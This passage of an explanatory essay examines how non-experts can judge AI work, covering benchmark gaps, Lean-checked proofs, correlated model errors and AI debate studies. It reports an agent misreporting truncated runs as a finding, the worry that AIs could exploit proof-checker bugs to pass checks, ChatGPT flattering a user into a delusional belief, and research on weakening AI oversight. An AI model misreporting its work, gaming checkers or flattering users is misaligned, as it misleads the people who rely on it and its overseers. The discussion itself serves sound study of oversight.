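The same model did much worse on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

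Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A non-expert who checked the 22% would have found it accurate, and rerunning the experiment with the same settings would probably have produced a similar figure, even though Astra had misinterpreted what the figure meant.

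The gap remains in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's staff standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore have one of the best benchmark records and still fall short on this kind of work.

A well-specified question settles in advance what counts as an answer. In open-ended work, the model also has to decide what to test, what to leave out and which result matters, and a mistake in any of these decisions can spoil the work even if every calculation is correct. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where someone has to choose a theory and a question worth asking before there is a concrete calculation to do. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, AI agents are not good at switching to a simpler, equally interesting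 problem when the original proves too hard.

Open-ended work usually has more requirements, too, and failing even one may make the result unusable. If a report has ten independent requirements and a model meets each 95% of the time, it meets all ten about 60% of the time.

An AI's success rate also depends on the standard its work has to meet. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which models from late 2025 produced "minimally sufficient" work on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing work rated "superior" never exceeded 50%. Current models would probably do better at both levels, but a claim that an AI "succeeds 65% of the time" will still mean little unless it includes the standard used.

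The way the physics and office tests selected their tasks also widened the gap between their results. Chandra and colleagues needed problems with easily verified answers, which excludes much of what physicists do. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so the remaining tasks make AI look somewhat worse at Epoch's work than it is. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on the clearly defined tasks within their own test, so task selection doesn't explain the whole contrast.

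Like a physics problem, the patient's question about whether the trial included anyone over 75 has one answer, and she knows what would count as getting it right. The founder's question about whether his program is safe to launch is more like Epoch's tasks. He can replace part of it with narrower questions, such as whether one customer can open another's booking, but listing all of those questions takes the judgment he hoped to get from the AI.

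It has also become harder to tell where a model's good performance ends. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Readers could once take an invented citation as a sign that a task was beyond a model's abilities, and they now get fewer such signs.

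### Old findings about particular models

Most non-experts will never see a model's test results. They are more likely to read that a study found AI good or bad at something, and the study may have tested a system quite different from the one they use.

*Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026, audited 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, mainly in medicine and other applied fields. It used Epoch's index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

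The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts examined gave a test date. For the rest, the audit assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Also, only 21% of the full texts about models with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on.

Settings can greatly affect a test score. The audit started from a score of 80.8% on a software test and estimated that an older model with no reasoning mode, no tools and a minimal set-up would have scored about 10%. That estimate is rough, because only three of its nine steps came from direct measurements on the same test, and those three also involved changes of model.

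Abstracts also increasingly draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models, and the odds of one doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. A patient who reads that AI can't interpret medical evidence may ignore a current chatbot that would have pointed out the age limit. If she reads instead that researchers got excellent results from a company's strongest model with every tool switched on, she may just as easily assume that the free version on her phone is as good.

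The audit didn't repeat any of the experiments, so it can't show that newer models have overtaken every unfavourable finding. It warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." It also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Whether a finding is favourable or unfavourable, a reader should therefore check which model the researchers tested, when, and with what settings and tools.

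### Scoring explanations after the truth comes out

The missing evidence is a record of the explanations themselves. Researchers could save a random sample of the explanations that AI systems give to non-experts, with the question, date, model version and settings, and have the system state how likely its main claim is to be right. Experts would score each explanation soon afterwards on whether it was faithful to the work and seemed correct. The researchers would score it again later against new findings, such as the results of a larger trial, a security team's examination of the program, or a gap found in the proof.

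The researchers will learn the truth about some kinds of claims more often than others. Drugs that sell well get more follow-up trials, and famous theorems get more scrutiny. To keep prominent cases from dominating the record, the researchers would need to pay for a thorough investigation of a random sample of the rest.

They could then compare error rates on claims that people can check at once with those on claims that take years to settle. If the true rates were 5% and 15%, they would need about 140 explanations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

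By the time the later scores arrived, developers would have replaced the models. The records would still be useful if they showed how well the early scores predicted the later ones. If medical explanations that passed the experts' first review proved right 97% of the time across several generations of models, the patient would have some reason to trust a new model whose explanations had passed only the first review. If the figure kept changing between generations, she would know not to rely on that figure.

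## What a machine-checked proof settles for a reader who cannot follow it

An AI's record matters less when a program can check the particular piece of work, as is now common in mathematics. An author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean examines every step, unlike a judge who samples only a few. The schoolteacher can therefore have excellent reason to believe a theorem whose proof she will never follow, as long as she knows exactly which theorem was proved.

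### How a proof checker works

Every step in a formal proof rests on the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. These proofs have so many steps that people generally use software to check them (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that 3 is odd. An odd number is one that equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, so the proof has to supply a *k*. Lean accepts the proof if the author supplies 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 is 3, and rejects it if the author supplies 2, because the result is 5. In a longer proof, Lean likewise checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from definitions, axioms or results it has already accepted.

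A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the final check of a proof. It should reject a wrong step whether an AI found it by insight or by trying millions of combinations, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people briefly found many in Lean and other checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one try without instructions to do so. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

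These precautions had a severe test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it, on four grounds:

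- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two comparison programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean accepts whatever follows from an author's assumptions, so it would have accepted a one-line proof if Alpöge had added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom.

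### What the checker leaves to the reader

The teacher can't read Lean, so she relies on three things that the kernel can't check: that the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians would write it, that the definitions and axioms are the intended ones, and that the AI's explanation describes the theorem that the code proves.

Suppose an AI sets out to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The proof is then trivial, because any even number *n* is 1 + (*n* − 1), and both terms are odd. The proof checker Lean would correctly accept it, but the proof would show only that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers.

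Mismatches also arise without any mistake in the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers need to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for these papers. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the post estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

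OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. But a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main theorem" would have been wrong at least 13% of the time, even if all of Lean's checks were correct.

Lean does not check the AI's explanation of a proof. When Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove a result about fluids, Lean verified the proof, but Scientific American reports that Buckmaster found the AI's English explanation barely readable. An explanation could also be readable and wrong. If an AI tells the teacher why the Riemann hypothesis is true, the Lean proof is evidence that the hypothesis is true, but not that the AI has given the right reason.

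### The force in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians wondered whether, according to the equations, a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that it could.

The precise result in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force while its total energy stays finite. "Smooth" means that the force is mathematically well behaved, so the blowup doesn't come from an infinitely strong push. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives gravity and a propeller as examples of outside forces.

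The official prize problem offers four statements to prove. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly, and statements C and D are that a fluid with a smooth outside force can break down. OpenAI proved C and D. That resolved the prize problem, but A and B could still have been true, because fluids might have broken down only under an outside force.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the force until after the first paragraph. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also omits it, reporting that the equations sometimes break down "under extreme conditions". A chatbot working from either text could easily have told the teacher that AI had proved a fluid can blow up by itself.

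In September nobody had proved blowup without a force, though mathematicians expected it, as Terence Tao (2026) noted in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* the day before OpenAI's announcement. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, which Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. So the chatbot's claim would have turned out to be true, but for ten weeks the teacher would have treated an expert conjecture as if a machine had checked it.

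Leaving out the force is the same kind of change as leaving an age limit out of a trial summary. If the chatbot leaves it out but still says that the fluid starts at rest, the claim is also false, because a fluid at rest stays at rest when nothing pushes it. The teacher might notice that without knowing any of the mathematics.

She could also draw the wrong conclusion about real water. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, and Quanta Magazine points out that blowup has no immediate practical consequences.

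### What "proved secure" can mean

Proof checkers work on software too, and the founder faces the same problem with the word "proved". Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that small test programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time.

This is much stronger than passing tests. Even if the limit were only 16 bytes, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of that length, far too many to test.

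But suppose the founder's booking system uses the library, and an AI tells him that the library is "proved secure" because of this guarantee. His system isn't one of the test programs, it probably isn't single-threaded because it serves many customers at once, and customers may upload files larger than the limit. Most importantly, a program with no memory errors can still show one customer another customer's card details. He needs to know which program the proof covers, for which inputs, and which kinds of failure it rules out.

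Even experts leave out conditions when they summarize these claims. In *Lean*, a set of slides from March 2026, Leo de Moura (2026) described how an AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved it correct "for every possible input". The theorem in de Moura's May slides guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, but only for data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes).

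That guarantee is valuable, but it covers much less than "correct" might suggest. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it, without saving any space. The guarantee also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files from elsewhere, which would worry the founder more.

### Human reviews of ten AI proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean version. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found that no error in any main result had been confirmed after further scrutiny.

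The reviewers had not reconstructed all ten proofs. In the first chapter, one reviewer recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, and got OpenAI's value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. The third chapter relies on theorems from earlier papers, and a reviewer stressed that those papers' conventions must match the new proof's. For the eighth chapter, one reviewer asked for major revisions because some passages were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that chapter as incompletely verified, which does not mean that it contains an error.

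They ask readers to distinguish the claim in the Lean code, the theorem in the written paper, and the achievement advertised in the announcement. The project asked reviewers to compare the Lean statement with the written theorem, but only some reports focused on this. Comparing the theorem with the advertised achievement is a separate task that requires judging what was new and how much it matters.

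The fourth chapter shows why the exact claim matters. OpenAI's result gives infinitely many counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when two algebraic structures must be the same. Another mathematician independently found a single counterexample, which confirms that the conjecture is false but not that there are infinitely many counterexamples of OpenAI's kind.

The doubts about the eighth chapter matter less to the teacher than to a mathematician who wants to reuse the method and needs any gaps in the written argument filled. OpenAI's records list no missing steps in the Lean proofs of the main results. If the formal statement in Lean matches the written theorem, the theorem is true even if the written argument has gaps. The teacher mainly needs someone competent to have compared the two statements.

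Human reviewers can also be wrong. One found what looked like an error in the sixth chapter, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a line over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection would have been reasonable if OpenAI had written the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after checking the original.

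Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project, made contributions to it that included the mistaken objection, and used AI to help write the audit. They warn that 18 documents don't amount to 18 independent reviewers. Their favourable verdict would be stronger evidence if it came from outsiders, but they had little to gain by publicising their own error.

### A book that labels what has been checked

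Readers could avoid many of these misunderstandings if authors stated how far each result had been checked. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (Le Chen, 2026) does this for a book about random waves that AI systems largely drafted. A public table lists, for every result, what has been checked and how a reader can check it.

According to the preface, Lean checks some results in full. For others, it checks only the finite and algebraic steps, or assumes facts from analysis without verifying them. Lean does not check two of the four main theorems at all, and no human has yet read the technical chapters in full. Chen takes responsibility for the book and promises to correct or withdraw any faulty claims.

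Describing this book simply as "checked in Lean" would have been misleading, because that was true of only part of it. With the table, the teacher can look up the one theorem she cares about. She still has to trust that Chen filled it in honestly, but an author who wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to volunteer that nobody had read the whole book. The founder could ask his AI for a similar table, with a row for each part of his program and a column for what nobody has tested.

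### Whether acceptance should wait for understanding

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, and mathematicians have argued ever since about proofs that nobody can read. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A computer checked nearly 2,000 cases. Haken remarked that it could also print the full proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, but he questioned who wanted to see it.

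The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that because no mathematician could survey the whole proof, accepting it meant relying on a kind of experiment. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argued instead that knowledge gained from a computer proof need not be empirical, and compared relying on the computer to relying on another person's word. On either view, the teacher needs the computer to be reliable.

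In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) describes what he considers a more important change since the four-colour proof, whose strategy people devised and could explain to one another. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long, and soon after its release Gamburd knew of nobody who had read it in full. He fears that AI will soon produce proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime, because training rewards a proof for passing the checker and not for being readable.

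Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Some failed proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal, and a correct proof that teaches them nothing is not, by itself, a contribution to mathematics. They discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would ruin mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

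Some evidence supports this worry. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports Tao's observation that people who get results from AI often can't answer questions about them or give talks, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. STOC's requirement that an author explain the paper on video is one response.

The case for accepting a proof before anyone understands it starts from what philosophers call the Standard View. As Weatherall and Wolfson describe it, this view holds that an informal proof is correct only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof, and that a formal proof is enough to justify the theorem. Waiting for understanding can also cause long delays. Anthropic, writing about its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, points out that it can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to be confident in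 it.

Even someone who understands a proof can doubt it. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin then verified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate accepting a theorem as true from accepting its proof as a contribution to mathematics. Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. A reader who cannot follow the proof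 can believe the theorem as soon as the checks are complete, without waiting for mathematicians to decide how much credit the proof deserves.

Understanding a proof still helps in one way to check whether a claim is true, because someone who follows the proof may notice that it proves the wrong theorem. This added little for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted its formal statement before the proof existed. When an AI has written dozens of new definitions along with the proof, the teacher should wait for independent experts to examine those definitions before trusting the result.

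Formal proofs might eventually help people like her understand the mathematics as well. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links each step of a written proof to Lean code, so that readers can try the step on particular numbers. One of its theorems is that *x*² − 1 is never prime when *x* is a whole number above 2. If a reader tries *x* = 2, she gets 3, which is prime, and the tool highlights the step that fails, so she can see why the theorem requires *x* to be above 2.

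In a small study of 16 people, those who used the tool gave more correct and more detailed answers about proofs than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. The tool handles only the kind of proof taught in an introductory course, so it can't yet help the teacher with two hundred pages.

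## What a second AI or an opposing AI adds

Most explanations include nothing that a proof checker can verify. The patient and the founder can still get a second opinion from another AI in seconds, for almost nothing. They can ask it whether it agrees with the first AI or ask it to look for mistakes.

### When agreement adds weight

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling the followers, even if there are thousands of them and each is as reliable as he is. A follower who adopts only 80% of his opinions, without regard to which are true, is just as uninformative, because she would have been equally likely to agree with him if he had been wrong.

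So a second voice adds weight only if

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) > P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong).

Suppose two AI models each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and each gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 810 questions and both are wrong on 10. An answer they agree on then has a 98.8% chance of being right (810 out of 820). If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, both are right on 850 questions and both are wrong on 50, so the chance falls to 94.4% (850 out of 900).

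The founder needs to be more than 95% confident to launch. With the earlier figures of a £4,000 gain against a £76,000 loss, launching because two models agree would on average earn him about £3,000 in the first case and lose him about £440 in the second. He cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both he sees only two yes answers.

Adding an equally good second model also doesn't get him more right answers, but it lets him sort the questions by how far he can trust the answers. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, they agree on 900 questions and disagree on 100. He can be 94.4% confident in the answers they agree on. Each model is right on 50 of the other 100, so he has good reason to pay the engineer for those.

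### How many errors models share

Models make the same errors much more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them using different designs.

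Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. When they had models mark other models' answers without an answer key, the markers favoured models similar to themselves. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a more capable Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

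For yes/no questions, the useful measure is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models always fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both are wrong. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

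*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, *ρ* is about 0.44, which is at the high end of what researchers have measured.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
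|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 98.8% |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues, models' written verdicts) | 96.2% |
| 0.39 (Kohli, nine models acting as judges) | 94.9% |
| 0.46 (Chen, a mix of easier tests) | 94.3% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 90.0% |

The correlations come from different tasks and models, so the founder can't tell which one applies to his program. But they suggest he should expect a figure closer to 95% than to 99%.

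Asking more models helps less than people might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. On one set of 1,000 items, they agreed unanimously on 319 and were right on 90.9% of those. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli calculates that *k* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges like these could never raise that number above 2.6.

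Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, but people disagreed a good deal about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That explanation is less plausible in mathematics. Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That is a small number, and a faulty answer key would produce the same result. If the key is right, though, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

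Taking a majority vote among models can do worse than asking the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a reader who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which answer is right.

Choosing a second system from another company, which is the usual advice, may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. Error rates matter as much as correlation does. In the example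 of two models that are each right 90% of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.39 to 0.29 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 4.5% to 3.6%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.39 reduces it to 2.1%. The founder should therefore choose a very accurate second model over a less accurate one from another company.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so repetition was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones make far fewer errors on these questions, but a model that misunderstands a question may well misunderstand it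 the same way fifty times. Models are also biased judges of their own work. When Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own office tasks, the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that catches some shared errors even when no one knows the right answer. The reader asks each model about a claim and its opposite in separate chats. The patient could ask in one chat whether the trial included anyone over 75, and in another whether everyone was 75 or younger. If a model says yes to both, it has made at least one mistake. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model can get both questions wrong and still be consistent.

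### One chatbot's reassurance and another's doubt

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, tried both kinds of second opinion in May 2025. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how ChatGPT persuaded him over three weeks and some 300 hours that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT told him his formulas could break the encryption that protects payments, so he wrote to security agencies to warn them. He hadn't finished high school and couldn't assess the formulas or the code.

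Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. By Goldman's test, those reassurances were worth very little, because the conversation was already based on the assumption that the discovery was real, and ChatGPT would probably have given them whether or not it was.

Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, but his first attempt didn't help. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, reports that Brooks asked leading questions. Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, his would be a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the odds of such a discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks then spent half an hour copying each chatbot's replies to the other, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that the discovery was false.

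According to Michigan Public (2026), Brooks had already begun to doubt the discovery before he consulted Gemini, because the experts he had written to didn't reply. Starting a new chat also seems to have mattered more than switching to another company's AI. When the Times gave Claude and Gemini excerpts from the middle of his conversation with ChatGPT and asked them to continue it, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. This was a rough test, because the excerpts contained fewer than 20 messages, and it used 2025 models whose makers have since worked on the problem. But the result fits Goldman's analysis, because a second AI that starts from the first one's conversation risks becoming a follower. The friends who saw Brooks's screenshots faced the same risk, and some of them came to believe in the discovery too.

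Goldman described two ways a second opinion can be at least partly independent. The second expert may reach the conclusion separately, as when two scientists run different experiments. Or she may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only if those objections fail. The founder can try the first way by giving another AI his program without mentioning that anyone has called it safe. He can try the second by sharing the first AI's reasons and asking whether they are sound.

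Gemini also seems to have based its verdict mainly on how rarely anyone makes such a discovery, so it might have given the same verdict on a real one. Brooks needed to consider that rarity more than anything else. But the founder's program isn't an extraordinary discovery, so general implausibility won't tell him whether it is safe. He needs a critic to examine the code.

### Human judges who hear both sides

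Brooks had improvised a debate by passing messages between two chatbots. Carro and colleagues tested whether debates help people who know little about a subject. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as supersonic aircraft. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in a pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. In a comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge could question a single copy that argued for one of the statements.

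Across all its conditions, the experiment collected 507 human judgments. Each participant chose a statement before and after the session.

| What people got | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it is smaller than it looks because the debate group started below 50% accuracy. Carro and colleagues chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Random guessing after the debate would have raised the group's accuracy to about 50%, and its final accuracy was 7.6 points above that. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 80 judged one-sided advice, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in final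 accuracy of about −6 to 24 points. The experiment gives some reason to think that debate is better than one-sided advice, but it doesn't settle the question.

In this experiment, both sides of a debate had equally good advocates, and the one-sided adviser defended each statement in turn, so it was wrong half the time. An ordinary chatbot is wrong less often. When the researchers asked several leading models the same questions before any debate, without assigning them beliefs, the models got about 85% to 93% right. A person who had asked one of them and believed its answer would have done far better than the people who judged debates.

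The debate can still add to what the reader already knows. If people are equally good at recognising true and false statements, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 57.6/42.4, or 1.36. The explanations that convinced Palod and colleagues' readers, including the one that gave both sides, had about the same ratio. A founder who is 77% confident that his program is safe could move to 82% after a debate persuaded him. A weighted vote, with a ratio of 1.88, would take him to 86%.

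A patient alone with her phone can't do much with voting, but she could show the same debate to a few relatives and ask each for a verdict and a confidence rating. They should probably give their verdicts before they talk, since discussion after the debate barely changed people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Confidence was worth recording because judgments rated at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, though only 28% were rated that high.

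Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. People who read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance. The researchers point out that this was close to the 57.6% for people who answered a question about the debated claim, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a large difference. A patient who has followed a debate about one drug shouldn't assume that she can now judge claims about a similar one.

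Debate among AI judges gave mixed results. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could have been due to chance. Some panels of AI judges then discussed their verdicts. On panels of three copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. On panels that mixed models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. The judges on mixed panels also had different invented personas, so the mix of models may not explain the difference. Still, a product that reports the "consensus" of several copies of one model could be reporting conformity.

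Earlier experiments, which both Carro's and Elasky's groups review, also had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than one-sided advice when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had little or no benefit over having the judge answer directly when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

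### A critic who is free to agree

A debate with assigned sides always produces an objection, even when there is nothing to object to. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a more natural arrangement in which the critic could agree. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its answer, and the critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right, and the researchers could check its verdict because each problem had tests or a known solution.

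The study compared five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The table shows gains in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what it had read.

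| Stronger model and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

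The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less than it did without a critic. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent, these five pairings can't show whether either would be enough by itself. Both plausibly matter, since a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer, and a judge that only repeats the critic will repeat its mistakes.

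Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers left out the rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Having a second model argue for its own answer, with no critic, didn't close the gap on the programming problems. This is convenient for readers, because one independent critique takes a minute and a full debate can take an evening.

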